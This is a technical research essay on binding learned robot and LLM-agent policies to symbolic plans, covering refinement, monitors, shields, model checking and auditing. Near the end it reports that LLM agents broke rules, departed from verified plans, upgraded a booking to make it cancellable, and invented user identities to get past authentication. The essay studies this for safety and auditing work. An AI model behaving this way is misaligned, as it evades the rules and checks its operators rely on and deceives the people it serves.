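Every state in L is reachable, and every reachable state is in U. The planner can compute the same sets for a whole plan. If the plan's lower set contains a goal state, some way of carrying out the plan succeeds. If its upper set contains none, the planner can discard the plan at once. The semantics is "angelic" because the agent itself chooses how to carry out each step, and it chooses the way that suits its goal.

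*Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) uses a stricter condition, a bisimulation between the abstract and detailed models. When it holds, an agent can plan with the abstract model and execute the plan in the detailed one. *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2023) extends this to actions with uncertain outcomes. Under one further condition, if the agent has a strategy for completing a high-level program, it also has one for completing some detailed version of it. However, the theorem excludes programs with concurrent parts, so it doesn't directly cover a team plan whose streams run at the same time.

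### Why a learned policy usually has neither property

Most learned models of plan steps guarantee less than downward refinement, which requires that each abstract action produce its effects from every state in which its preconditions hold. Chitnis, Silver and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Relational Transition Models for Bilevel Planning*, require only that it do so from at least one state. In their example, a robot has to put a red block in a blue area. The one-step plan works if a green block stands slightly to one side and fails if the green block leaves too little room, although the symbolic facts are the same in both cases. Chitnis and colleagues note that earlier systems with a symbolic planner above learned policies assumed downward refinement.

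*Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* (Chen, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) defines the property for uncertain outcomes. For every high-level policy that solves the abstract problem, there must be a low-level policy that solves the real one. Each move of that low-level policy must also either leave the abstract state unchanged or lead to an abstract state that the high-level policy allows next.

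The corridor plan fails this test because robot A's first step into the corridor changes the abstract state to "A in corridor", which is neither the state before "A crosses" nor the state after it. Splitting "A crosses" into "A enters" and "A leaves" solves this problem, but B can still block the doorway if it has its own policy.

Even when downward refinement holds, it shows only that a suitable low-level policy exists, and training may produce a different one. Angelic semantics has the same limitation. Let I be the set of states from which the next step can start, and E(π, s) the set of states where the learned policy π may stop. An angelic guarantee for a network would need only the first of these conditions, but relying on the network requires the second:

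some state in R(h, s) is in I

every state in E(π, s) is in I

A planner that can simulate its robots may detect a failure before anything moves. In *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (Silver, Athalye and colleagues, 2022), the planner tries out each learned skill in a known, deterministic simulator and goes back to an earlier choice if the skill fails. Without an accurate simulator, the planner detects an unsuitable plan when the robots get stuck.

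### Infeasible steps and missed goals

*VisualPredicator* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways a high-level plan can fail. A plan is infeasible if one of its skills fails to execute. It is "not satisficing" if every skill executes but the robot doesn't reach the goal.

In the corridor, the plan is infeasible if someone has left a box in cell 4 that A cannot push. The second failure is harder to notice. Suppose A crosses, its step ends, and B then crosses in the opposite direction. The planning model assumes that A stays in the east room, because no later step moves it. But A's network is still running and may steer A back into the corridor behind B. If it does, the goal "A in east room and B in west room" is false even though both steps succeeded. The designer could prevent this by giving A a "hold position" step.

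Liang and colleagues use both kinds of failure to improve the abstract model. Their system tries one plan after another and compares the states where a skill worked with those where it didn't. It then prompts a vision-language model to write code for new facts that could distinguish the two. After enough failed crossings, a system like this might add "doorway clear" to A's preconditions. This is a reasonable way to learn in a simulator, where a failed crossing does no harm.

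### Wrong labels

The planner receives only the facts that the labelling function outputs. Liang and colleagues use vision-language models to decide whether a fact is true, and warn that none is fully accurate, even for simple questions such as whether the robot is holding a jug. The robot's arm may hide the handle from the camera. To reduce such errors, they also give the model the previous image, action and answer.

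Matoses Gimenez, Papuc and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models*, measured both the label errors and their effect on planning. A simulated robot arm rearranged six blocks in tasks requiring one to 14 skills, and a neural network estimated the blocks' positions from three cameras. The symbolic description derived from these estimates was entirely correct in 90% of scenes. For tasks of one to six skills, the symbolic method's success rate averaged only one percentage point lower with the estimated positions than with the true ones. If every mistake were fatal and independent, a six-skill task would succeed at most 0.9⁶, or 53%, of the time.

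The robot probably recovered from most mistakes because it looked again and made a new plan after every skill, and had five more turns than the shortest solution needed. The labels also had a limited role, since they only determined which skills the planner considered. A learned model ranked the options using the estimated positions, which had a median error of only 2.3 mm for blocks 4 cm wide.

Unlike a misplaced block, a collision can't be corrected afterwards. Suppose the labelling function has a 1% chance at each move of wrongly reporting that A has reached the east room. If it reports six times while A is in the corridor, B receives at least one false signal in 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6%, of crossings. Requiring two matching reports in a row would cut this to about 0.05% if the errors were independent. The second report would help much less if a pillar hid A from the same camera for several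 moves. Matoses Gimenez and colleagues measured labels only when the robot and blocks were at rest, and labels for moving robots may be less accurate.

### Where one policy stops and the next one starts

A hand-off failure occurs when one policy finishes in a state from which the next was never trained to start. The corridor plan can cause one even if both robots learn their steps perfectly. A makes "A in east room" true soonest by stopping in the first cell of that room, which is the doorway, and its step ends there. B is behind A and has to leave through the same doorway, but has never practised with A standing in it. If A's policy is trained to finish as soon as possible, this failure will happen on every run.

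Silver and colleagues describe a similar problem with a robot that uses a stick to press buttons. The fact "robot is holding the stick" is true for any grip, but the robot needs to hold the stick lower down to reach distant buttons. Their planner therefore samples several possible end states for each skill and checks whether the later skills work from those states.

The Household test in Guan, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022), *Leveraging Approximate Symbolic Models for Reinforcement Learning via Skill Diversity*, includes a case where the missing information isn't visible in the scene. A robot has to fetch a key, open a door and go to a target in the next room. It also has to recharge on the way, but one version of the symbolic model omits this requirement. A policy trained only to open the door goes straight to it and opens it, as the plan requires, but the robot arrives with an empty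 battery and can't go any further.

Some evidence suggests that hand-offs also fail in teams. Hösch and colleagues suspected that switching skills sometimes left their game-playing networks in situations unlike those they had trained in, but did not measure how many losses this caused.

### Meeting a step's effect in the wrong way

A policy can also satisfy a plan step in a way nobody intended. If B is standing in the doorway, A's quickest way to reach the east room may be to push B aside, which the step "A crosses" doesn't forbid.

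In another version of the Household test, the symbolic model treats all keys as equivalent, although only the red key opens the door. A policy trained to make "has key" true picks up the nearest key, which is the wrong one. In a second test by Guan and colleagues, an agent must build a ladder from several pieces of wood, but the model's action for processing wood requires only one piece. The learned policy takes one piece to the workshop, which completes the step but leaves too little wood for the ladder.

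A teammate can also complete a step by accident, as when an agent in MaRePReL's office world walks over coffee meant for another. In the SOMARL tests, the teams that learned to move the box into the trap had no symbolic planner. Neither Prabhakar and colleagues nor Mu and colleagues counted how often planner-directed agents completed a step in an unwanted way, so it is an inference that such teams do this as single robots do.

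### Teammates that adapt to each other

Robots that train together can develop conventions that no plan step describes. Suppose the east room is a square of four cells, with the doorway in its north-west corner. A arrives in the doorway and has to make room for B to leave. In one training run, B learns to wait in the cell east of the doorway and A learns to turn south. In another run, B learns to wait in the cell south of the doorway and A learns to turn east. Each pair works, but if engineers combine A from the first run with B from the second, A will turn towards the cell that B occupies. If both conventions are equally common, about half of mixed pairs will fail, even though every robot passed its tests with its original partner.

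A shield would turn this collision into a stand-off. Both conventions satisfy the plan, because "B in east room" is true under each. To make the robots interchangeable, the designer would have to specify where B waits.

Two multi-agent experiments provide related evidence. Shah and colleagues found that robots often obstructed each other after finishing their own tasks unless they could see the whole team's progress. Chatterji and Acar found that agents without shields became more cooperative when they shared networks with shielded ones. In both experiments, training with others changed behaviour that an agent's own task or shield didn't specify. Neither experiment measured what happens when a robot gets a new partner under the same symbolic plan, so the prediction about mixed pairs is also an inference.

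### Finer steps and invariants

A designer can respond to these failures by making the plan more detailed. In the corridor, adding "A clears the doorway" after A's crossing would fix the hand-off to B. If the model treats the two doorways as separate areas, each robot can be in any of five places instead of three. There are then 23 possible combinations instead of nine, since two robots cannot share a doorway. The planner can still handle this easily.

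Each new step also needs its own policy and labels and creates another hand-off, and the chance of completing the plan is the product of the steps' success rates. Matoses Gimenez and colleagues tested an extreme case of fine-grained planning, in which a learned model planned individual arm movements instead of complete skills. It succeeded in 1% of the tasks that needed a single skill and in none of the longer ones, while planning with labelled skills succeeded in 93–96% of tasks that needed up to six. This shows that planning every movement can work worse than planning complete skills, but the baseline was not a symbolic planner, so the result doesn't show how many steps a symbolic plan should have.

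An invariant is a condition that must hold throughout a step, such as "B stays out of the doorway and the corridor while A crosses". It covers the time between the preconditions and the effects, and can rule out some unwanted methods as well as bad outcomes. For example, "A does not touch B" would forbid A from pushing B aside.

Writing an invariant into the plan doesn't make a network obey it. A shield or a set of local masks has to enforce it, and the premises of the shield proofs must hold. Without that enforcement, a monitor can only report that the network has broken the invariant. The designer also has to know which condition matters, and the model needs a fact that expresses it. For example, a designer couldn't add "the battery stays above 20%" to the Household model that has no battery level.

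### Monitors and replanning

An execution monitor compares what happens with what the plan predicts. If they differ, the planner replans from the current state. In the block-stacking test, each labelled skill worked 98% of the time, so six in a row would succeed about 89% of the time without correction. With replanning and spare turns, the robot completed 93–96% of those tasks. It finished one 14-skill task after 16 skills, having corrected two placements.

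A monitor that checks only facts, as MaRePReL's does, can miss a lack of progress. *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (Keller, Tanneberg and Peters, 2025) runs each skill until its effects are true, so a robot that can never achieve them could continue indefinitely. A time limit helps. If a crossing normally takes seven moves, the monitor could report a failure after 20. But the planner also needs a way to continue from the point of failure. If A is stuck in cell 6, the original corridor model has no suitable action, because "A crosses" can start only in the west room.

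The planner also needs information about the failure, or it may produce the same plan again. When a simulated run fails, the method of Chitnis and colleagues identifies the objects responsible and requires an earlier action to deal with them. If A would hit B in the doorway, the planner would look for a plan that moves B first. This works without a fact for the doorway, but it requires an action that can move B. The only such action in the corridor plan is "B crosses", which cannot start until A has crossed.

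In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning with Incremental Knowledge for Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026) use a network's failures to update the planner's map. In one example, a network trained in an empty maze has to navigate one with walls. The planner initially treats every route as open. When the network fails to reach an intermediate goal, the monitor passes its findings to the planner, which removes that route. In navigation tests, this required less training than first learning a map of the whole environment.

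The method assumes that the environment is unknown but does not change, and a moving teammate violates that assumption. If B is in the doorway when A first tries to leave, the planner could record a wall there and never send A that way again. With teammates, the planner would need to let such records expire or store B's position with them.

Some failures also cannot be repaired. In a test by Guan and colleagues based on the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a ladder breaks after one use. The agent needs the ladder to climb back up, so it has to go down through a tube. An agent that climbs down the ladder completes its step but loses its only way back. A monitor can detect this failure only after it has happened.

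### Learning with an incomplete model

Guan and colleagues accept that the symbolic model will be incomplete and use it only as a guide. They require much less than downward refinement. At least one run that reaches the goal must make the facts true in the order given by at least one abstract plan, and the model's goal facts must identify real goal states. Other plans may be wrong, and individual steps may be impossible to carry out as written.

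Their method, ASGRL, first finds the landmarks, which are facts that every valid plan makes true. It then learns several policies for each landmark and encourages them to end in different states. A policy z that reaches the landmark in state s receives the reward

r = 1 + α log p(z | s)

where p(z | s) is the estimated probability that policy z, and not one of the others, was the one that led to s. If only z ever ends in s, the probability is 1 and the logarithm is 0, so z gets the full reward. If two policies end there equally often, both lose 0.69α. For the landmark "door open", this pushes one policy to open the door with an empty battery and another to recharge first. A second learner then finds out which combination of policies reaches the final goal.

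Guan and colleagues compared ASGRL with four alternatives in the Household, ladder-building and *Montezuma's Revenge* tests, with ten training runs per method. ASGRL solved every task with a high success rate. The others failed, including a method that followed the symbolic plan strictly, one that gave a bonus for each landmark, and one that learned a single policy per landmark. The single-policy method used the same landmarks and learning algorithms as ASGRL, so its failure shows that the variety of policies was essential.

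ASGRL makes an incomplete plan more useful as advice but less useful as a constraint. It deliberately explores different ways of completing each step, some of which may be harmful. It guarantees that the advice leaves a route to the goal open, but this does not limit what the agent does along the way. The experiments also used only one agent. Two robots, each with three steps and four policies per step, would have 4⁶ = 4,096 possible combinations of policies.

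### Verifying the networks

A designer could also try to prove that the trained networks carry out the plan. This is straightforward in a small, finite environment. The two robots in the corridor have 182 possible placements. If their networks take only the current placement and plan step as input, a program can run both networks on every combination of placement and step, record where the robots go next, and check whether any path leads to a collision or a loop. If the networks choose actions at random with known probabilities, the program can calculate the exact chance of success.

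The size of the networks hardly matters for this method, since each case needs only one run of each network, but the number of cases grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten robots in the same 14 cells have about 3.6 billion possible placements, and the plan's steps multiply this further. The method also fails if a network uses continuous positions, because the cases cannot all be listed.

For continuous inputs, a verifier calculates bounds on what a network can output over a whole range of inputs. A small example shows why this is difficult. Suppose a network sets a robot's speed from its distance x to an obstacle, with x between 0 and 2 metres:

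speed = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

The designer wants to prove that the speed never exceeds 1.5. The first term can be as high as 2 and the second as low as 0, so treating them separately proves only that the speed is at most 2. The verifier can find a tighter bound by splitting the problem into two cases. If x is below 1, the speed is x. Otherwise it is x − (x − 1) = 1. The maximum is therefore 1, so the property holds.

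Each unit of this kind can double the number of cases, so 20 units can give about a million cases and 300 can give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers can avoid many of these cases by calculating tighter bounds, so whether they can handle a network depends on its structure and the property being proved as well as its size. To prove that A completes a crossing, the verifier also has to repeat the calculation for every move, using the range of positions from one move as the input to the next. It must also include B's network or cover everything that a contract allows B to do.

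The 2025 and 2026 teams with learned policies, such as MaRePReL, SpecMAGIC and the King of the Hill players, have no proofs of this kind, so they don't show how large a network or team can be verified under a symbolic planner. Chen and colleagues' system BISON, which controls a single robot, has a low-level network with fewer than 33,000 parameters, which is small for a deep network, but parameter count alone doesn't show that a verifier could handle it. They tested BISON and its competitors over 21,600 episodes, which doesn't amount to a proof. Delgrange and colleagues came closer to verification, but their exact calculations applied only to an abstract model, and their bound on its error was too loose to be useful.

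### Which guarantees survive

The table below shows what remains of a guarantee under each way of binding a team to a plan. An arbitrary policy may have any weights. A tested policy has passed independent tests with its actual teammates. A verified policy has a proof that covers its teammates' behaviour and every state it may start from. All entries assume correct labels, and the proofs also assume an accurate model of the environment.

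| How the plan binds the team | Arbitrary policy | Tested policy | Verified policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planner chooses the policy | Steps start only when their preconditions hold. Nothing limits what happens during a step or ensures that it ends. | The team succeeds at a measured rate, with a confidence bound for the tested conditions. | The team completes the plan with a proven probability, if each step always ends where the next can start. |
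| Planner shapes the reward | No limit on behaviour. A potential-based bonus preserves the equilibria, and a reward machine pays only for event sequences it accepts. | The same measured rate and bound. The reward adds no protection after training. | The proven property holds, and would hold whatever reward produced the policy. |
| Planner or shield removes actions | Removing actions enforces the plan's order or a safety rule at every move, if the shield's premises hold. Progress is not guaranteed. | The safety rule holds as before, and the team makes progress at a measured rate with the shield on. | The safety rule holds, and the proof can also cover progress with the shield on. |

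If the policy is arbitrary, removing actions is the only way to guarantee anything about the robots' behaviour during a step. The entries for tested and verified policies apply only until engineers retrain a robot, unless the proof already covers its new behaviour.

### What tighter plans exclude

A tighter plan excludes more bad behaviour, but usually some good behaviour as well. For example, the rule that only one robot may be in the corridor at a time prevents collisions there, but also stops robots going the same way from following each other. If each crossing takes seven moves, ten robots going one by one need at least 70 moves. If they followed each other with two empty cells between neighbours, each robot would finish three moves after the one in front, and all ten would be across in 34.

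The restrictions were clearly worthwhile in a study by Matoses Gimenez and colleagues. Their planner considered only skills whose hand-written preconditions were true, such as moving a block only when nothing was on top of it. When they removed the preconditions and effects from the planner, the success rate fell by 10 to 47 percentage points, depending on task length. The rules correctly described the simulated blocks, so they excluded moves that would have failed anyway.

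In the Household test, by contrast, the learner could not succeed if it followed the symbolic plan strictly. In the symbolic model, the door stayed open after the robot entered the next room, but in the test it closed automatically, so the strict learner kept trying to reach a state that didn't exist. Looser plans, such as those used to build maximally permissive machines, avoid some of these mistakes, but agents then have more to learn and their behaviour is harder for teammates to predict.

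It therefore makes sense to be strict where the designer is sure of the facts and a mistake would be irreversible, and looser elsewhere. In the corridor, that means enforcing the rule against collisions at every move and fixing where B waits, since A's crossing depends on it. A's network can set A's speed and its route through the east room.

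## What a plan lets an auditor check

Deciding where B must wait is useful only if someone can later check whether B waited there. An auditor has to check this from records, often without having seen the run. Judging whether a system is auditable involves four questions, and a readable plan helps answer some of them much more than others.

### One run, four questions

Suppose the plan is "A crosses, then B crosses" and the rule is that only one robot may be in the corridor at a time. Both networks run throughout, so B can move during A's step. The auditor receives this log:

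| Move | Plan step | Change in the facts | Positions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | "A crosses" starts | none | A in west room, B in east room |
| 1 | | A in corridor | A in cell 1 |
| 3 | | B in corridor | A in cell 3, B in cell 6 |
| 4 | | B in east room | A in cell 4, B in doorway |
| 7 | "A crosses" ends | A in east room | A in doorway, B beside it |
| 8 | "B crosses" starts | none | A moves out of the doorway |
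| 10 | | B in corridor | B in cell 6 |
| 16 | "B crosses" ends | B in west room | B in west room |

B broke the rule at move 3 and backed out one move later. The robots did not collide, and both reached their goals. Each audit question about this run needs a different record:

| Question | Record needed | Answer here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the plan satisfy the rule? | the plan, the model of actions and the rule | yes |
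| Did the robots follow the plan? | the facts at every move | no, because B entered at move 3 |
| Why did the planner send A first? | the planner's input, costs and rejected alternatives | not in the log |
| Does the plan explain what B did? | B's observations, its network and the probabilities of its actions | not for move 3 |

The second answer depends on how much the software logs and whether the labels are correct. If the software records only when steps start and end, the auditor sees only moves 0, 7, 8 and 16, and the run looks perfect.

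A symbolic planner lets an auditor answer the third question about as well as they could hope to. The planner may have sent A first because A's battery was lower, or because both orders scored the same and the program lists A before B. The auditor can rerun the planner with the two battery readings swapped. If it now sends B first and nothing else has changed, the battery readings determined the order.

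B's early entry is harder to explain, because the plan gives B no step at move 3. The labelling function may have wrongly reported that A was across. B may have made a random exploratory move, or its network may have learned to edge forward early to save time. With the network and its recorded inputs, the auditor can replay the decision. If the network gives "west" a probability of 0.97 with the false report and 0.02 without it, the false report explains the move. This test shows only which input mattered, not how training produced that response.

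### Checking a plan before anything moves

Auditors can answer the first question before the run by turning the plan into a state machine and giving it to a model checker. The usual form is a Kripke structure

K = (S, S₀, R, L)

where S is a finite set of states, S₀ the possible starting states, R the allowed transitions and L the labelling function.

For the corridor, each crossing has to be split into "enters" and "leaves", so that the model has states with a robot inside. Each robot is then waiting, inside or across, which gives nine combined states. The auditor writes the rule and the goal in LTL, with G for "always" and F for "eventually":

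G ¬(A in corridor ∧ B in corridor)

F (A in east room ∧ B in west room)

If someone splits the plan into one stream per robot and forgets both the link between them and the precondition that the corridor be empty, the four actions can occur in six orders. Four of these put both robots in the corridor at once. The model checker returns one as a counterexample, "A enters, B enters", which shows the engineer what to fix. Restoring the link leaves only one order, which satisfies both formulas.

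Bounded model checking does this search with a SAT solver. For runs of k actions, it builds the formula

Init(s₀) ∧ Trans(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Trans(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (the run breaks the rule)

and the solver looks for states that make it true. Any solution is a counterexample. In the corridor, k = 2 is enough to find the fault, and k = 4 covers the whole plan. For a system that can run longer than k actions, finding no solution rules out only short violations.

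### When a language model writes the state machine

A symbolic planner already has a formal model, so ordinary software can convert its plans for checking. Plans in plain English need translating first, and a translation error can invalidate the check. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) tested language models as translators on PlanBench, a public set of planning problems. They simplified its verification task by asking the system only whether a plan was valid, not why it failed.

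The language model saw one worked example. It then had to turn each fact into a true-or-false variable, set the initial values, write each action as an update that happens only when its preconditions hold, and add a counter to keep the actions in order. It also had to write the goal in LTL. The model checker NuSMV gave the verdict. For comparison, Ramani and colleagues asked the same language models to judge the plans directly:

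| Model and method | No usable answer | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, translation and NuSMV | 34.6% | 52.1% | 59.2% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o, direct judgement | 0% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5, translation and NuSMV | 6.9% | 95.9% | 99.4% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5, direct judgement | 0% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Precision is the share of accepted plans that were valid, and recall is the share of valid plans that the system accepted. All three scores exclude the cases with no usable answer, which were mostly files that NuSMV could not read. Counting those cases as errors lowers GPT-5's accuracy with NuSMV from 95.9% to about 89%.

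The formal method was less accurate than asking the language model directly, and with GPT-5 it took three times as long. Ramani and colleagues still favour it because the language model's direct judgements come with no formal guarantee. But NuSMV's guarantee applies to the translated model, and they found that some of GPT-5's translations passed the check without fully matching the original plan. Scoring only the valid or invalid verdict also counts a wrong translation as correct if it happens to produce the right verdict. A better argument for the formal method is that it produces a file a person can inspect, and a counterexample when the check fails.

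Translation accuracy can be much lower than these scores. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on safe language-model agents, cites a test in which GPT-4o translated planning problems into PDDL. The syntax was valid in 96.1% of cases, but only 24.8% of the translations had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. GPT-4o is an old model and newer ones may do better, but valid syntax is weak evidence that a translation has the right meaning.

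A mistranslated rule is particularly awkward because a run that breaks the intended rule can then pass the check. Suppose the rule is "B stays out until A is across", and the translator writes "whenever A is across, B eventually crosses". The run in the log satisfies the second formula even though B enters early.

### Soteria

In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai et al., 2026), a language model writes the plan in a formal language from the start. The agents are language models that call software tools, for example to cancel an airline booking. Beforehand, a language model drafts a contract for each tool, with conditions on its inputs and outputs, and a set of rules about sequences of calls. A person then checks the contracts and rules. This preparation took a few hours for each of the three benchmarks.

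One airline rule says that an agent must confirm that no flight on a booking has been flown before cancelling it:

∀ c : Cancel. ∃ c′ : NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.booking = c.booking ∧ c′.result = true

That is, for every cancellation c there must be an earlier check c′ on the same booking that returned "true".

A Soteria plan is a graph of states. Each transition can call a tool, store the result in a variable and move to another state, and a guard such as "hours since booking ≤ 24" determines which transition to take. Plans end in an accepting state, where the task is complete, or a halting state, where the agent cannot safely continue. A plan can also call a smaller plan that the software has already verified, much as an HTN planner breaks a task into subtasks, or call a language model to make a choice, with a condition that the answer must meet.

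Before the agent calls any tool, Soteria gives the plan to Dafny, an automated program verifier. Let Σ(s) be everything known about the variables on reaching state s. Dafny checks three things:

- **Contracts.** If a transition with guard g calls a tool with precondition P, then Σ(s) and g together must imply P.
- **Progress.** Every non-terminal state must be reachable, and Σ(s) must imply that at least one guard is true. A plan with the guards "under 24 hours" and "over 24 hours" fails, because it would get stuck at exactly 24.
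- **Rules.** Every route to a final state must satisfy every rule. To check this, Dafny tracks the order of the calls, their inputs and results, and which results contributed to each variable.

If a check fails, the language model gets the error and tries again, up to eight times in the main tests. The proof assumes that the tools behave as their contracts specify and that the language model's choices meet their stated conditions. Plans cannot contain loops.

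At run time, a monitor examines each proposed call together with all the earlier ones and blocks it if it would break a rule. This is a shield placed after the agent, except that it does not look ahead. Blocking calls cannot enforce a duty such as "read the file back after writing it", so Soteria checks such duties in the plan and again at the end of the task.

He and colleagues offer two ways of using the plan. In strict mode, the agent can make only the calls that the plan allows next. In worklist mode, it sees the remaining steps as guidance and can make any call that breaks no rule. An agent in worklist mode can therefore comply with every rule without following the plan.

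### What the Soteria tests measured

He and colleagues used 207 tasks from airline booking, retail orders and Toolathlon, a benchmark of long office and file tasks. They compared Soteria with an unguarded agent, a language-model judge and two other run-time monitors. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model completed without breaking a rule, with the best of the four alternatives first and Soteria second:

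| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 → 60.0 | 20.2 → 35.1 | 2.3 → 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 → 62.0 | 38.6 → 45.6 | 2.3 → 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 → 70.0 | 31.6 → 56.1 | 4.7 → 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 → 88.0 | 46.5 → 90.4 | 11.6 → 18.6 |

Soteria's agents broke no rules in any test. That result mostly follows from the design, because the monitor enforces the same rules used for scoring. While auditing the results, He et al. also corrected some rules and added others.

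The completion rates are more informative, although most come from a single attempt at each task. In five repeated runs of the airline test with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% and the best alternative 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. On Toolathlon, Opus completed 18.6% of the tasks under Soteria, compared with 30.2% without guardrails, counting tasks where it broke rules.

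The most useful result for an auditor comes from the airline test with the monitor switched off, which gives direct evidence that verifying a plan does not by itself make an agent follow it. The agents still had plans that Dafny had checked, but GPT-5.4-mini broke a rule in 20% of tasks and Gemini 3 Flash in 42%. GPT-5.4-mini's plans nearly always passed verification (65 of 68 in a related test), so most of its violations probably came from departing from the plan.

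In one of the unguarded runs, an agent also got round the purpose of a rule. Airline policy lets customers cancel business-class bookings, and the agent upgraded a booking to business class and then cancelled it, which He and colleagues call an unintended workaround. The monitor would have blocked this cancellation because the agent also skipped the check for flown flights. But the two printed cancellation rules would allow an agent to upgrade the booking, look it up again, check for flown flights and then cancel. Neither rule distinguishes a booking that was always business class from one the agent had just upgraded to make it eligible.

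All the reported tests used one agent at a time, so they provide no evidence about teams. Extending the method to teams would take more than adding agents to the log, because the rules compare the order of calls. This is straightforward when a single agent makes the calls in sequence, but with two agents, one could confirm a fact and the other could make it false before the first acted on it. The log would still satisfy the rule "check before cancelling", even though the check was out of date.

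### Where plan checking fits

Dantas and colleagues sort 38 studies by what they contribute. Fifteen verify plans or behaviour, ten enforce rules, eight deal with writing specifications and six provide background, with one study counted twice. The review also sorts the studies by timing, with 15 working before execution, eight during it, six afterwards and the rest at no fixed point. Ramani and colleagues verify before execution. The review doesn't cover Soteria, which combines specification, verification before execution and enforcement during execution.

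Verification before execution can cover a whole plan, but most methods need a finite plan that is known in advance. AgentProof checks workflow graphs with up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. It found structural faults in 27% of 18 workflows, and 55% failed a rule requiring human approval. Run-time monitors can handle plans that change, but their guarantees cover only one or a few actions at a time.

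Dantas and colleagues warn that blocking individual actions may not make tasks safe. In one study of customer-service agents, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. Some agents invented user identities to get past authentication. Soteria's results suggest that a plan can help by giving the agent a permitted action to take after a block, but the two studies used different tests and rules, so their completion rates aren't comparable. Offering an alternative can also work without a verified plan. Agent-C, a run-time method in the review, replaces forbidden calls with permitted ones. It raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task score from 66.1% to 70.6%.

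The review is incomplete. When Dantas and colleagues repeated their search in September, they found ten eligible studies that the first search had missed. They also give the lowest certainty rating to the evidence for seven of their nine main claims.

The review lists teams as an open problem, but one system it covers checks the task assignments that a language model writes for several robots against rules about collisions and order. With this check, an auditor can answer the first audit question for a team before any robot moves.

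### Do explanations help people predict a team?

A correct record is only useful if people can understand it. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with 116 people. Their software recorded how trained policies behaved in simulated search-and-rescue missions and built a smaller model from facts such as "victim detected" and "obstacle removed". From this model it produced a chart of the most likely order of tasks, showing which robots did each one. The robots had no symbolic planner, so the chart is in effect a plan reconstructed from their behaviour.

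Participants answered questions such as which robots are needed to remove an obstacle. They got 1.8 out of 2 right with the chart and 0.9 with an animation of the same run. Boggess and colleagues also tested short written answers to questions such as "When does the drone rescue the victim?" Participants scored 5.2 out of 6 with answers that kept only relevant facts and included the required teammates, and 2.3 with answers that did neither.

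The published significance tests appear to treat each person's several answers as separate observations. That overstates the certainty, but the differences are large enough to remain significant under a more cautious calculation. A bigger problem is that the unfiltered explanations often left out the information about cooperation needed to answer the questions, so the study shows that people do better when they are given the relevant facts.

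In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025) studied robots that act on their own local observations, with no common clock. Their software reconstructs a partial order of the robots' tasks. If robot 1 completes tasks P and Q and robot 2 completes R and Q, the summary puts P and R before the shared task Q but leaves P and R unordered. Written explanations use "must" for conditions with a known order and "may" for the rest.

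Twenty people answered questions about the summaries, and 21 predicted behaviour from the written explanations. The summaries raised the average score to 4.25 out of 6, from 3.1 with separate graphs for each robot. The written explanations improved predictions for all three types of question, by 2.2 to 3.0 standard deviations. These are very large effects, but both groups were small and came from university mailing lists.

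An explanation that accurately reports uncertainty can also be useless. In a warehouse task with four agents and 19 tasks, the explanation contained 153 conditions, all of them "may" conditions. In a rescue task with nine agents, 100 runs produced 100 different summaries, so the summary of one run would be a poor forecast of the next.

Both studies compared one form of explanation with another, and neither included a group that received no explanation. The participants answered questions and did not have to correct a team. The closest evidence here on correction is a study of 12 people, described by Dantas and colleagues, in which model checking helped users write better plans with VeriPlan, a planning tool. Those users were correcting a plan, whereas B's network may still make B edge into the corridor after an operator corrects B's plan.

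### Programs copied from networks

An auditor might prefer a readable version of the network itself. Eberhardinger, Maucher and Maghsudi trained networks for two agents that collect fruit on a 5 × 5 grid, some of which requires both agents (*Imitation Learning of Logical Program Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). They recorded 50 demonstrations and generated many small tests, such as "the fruit is to the east". They then used decision trees to combine these tests into logical formulas that predict the networks' actions. In each final policy, 25 formulas vote on the next action.

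The programs earned less than the networks on the original grid. They did much better on larger grids, but the networks had never trained on those and saw only part of each one. The programs can also run with more agents than the original two.

When all the agents used the same copied program, they blocked each other more often, and Eberhardinger and colleagues conclude that the program had not learned to get around another agent. They think this also explains the remaining gap between the programs and the networks. In the corridor, a copy with this fault would be least reliable when the robots meet, which is when an auditor needs it.

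The programs are not always easy to read either. Eberhardinger and colleagues print only the relevant part of the formula to explain one decision to pick up fruit, because the whole program would be too large.

If a program replaces the network, the auditor can inspect the rule that controls the robot. Otherwise the network stays in control, and the program only predicts what it will do. Even if the two agree on 99% of moves, with independent errors, there is a 15% chance that they disagree at least once over the 16 moves in the corridor log, and that move could be B's early entry.

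### When the log matches the plan

Suppose B had stayed in the east room until move 8, so that every entry matched the plan. A might have crossed because the plan required it, or because its network sends it east to its charger whenever its battery is low. Both explanations predict the same moves on this run.

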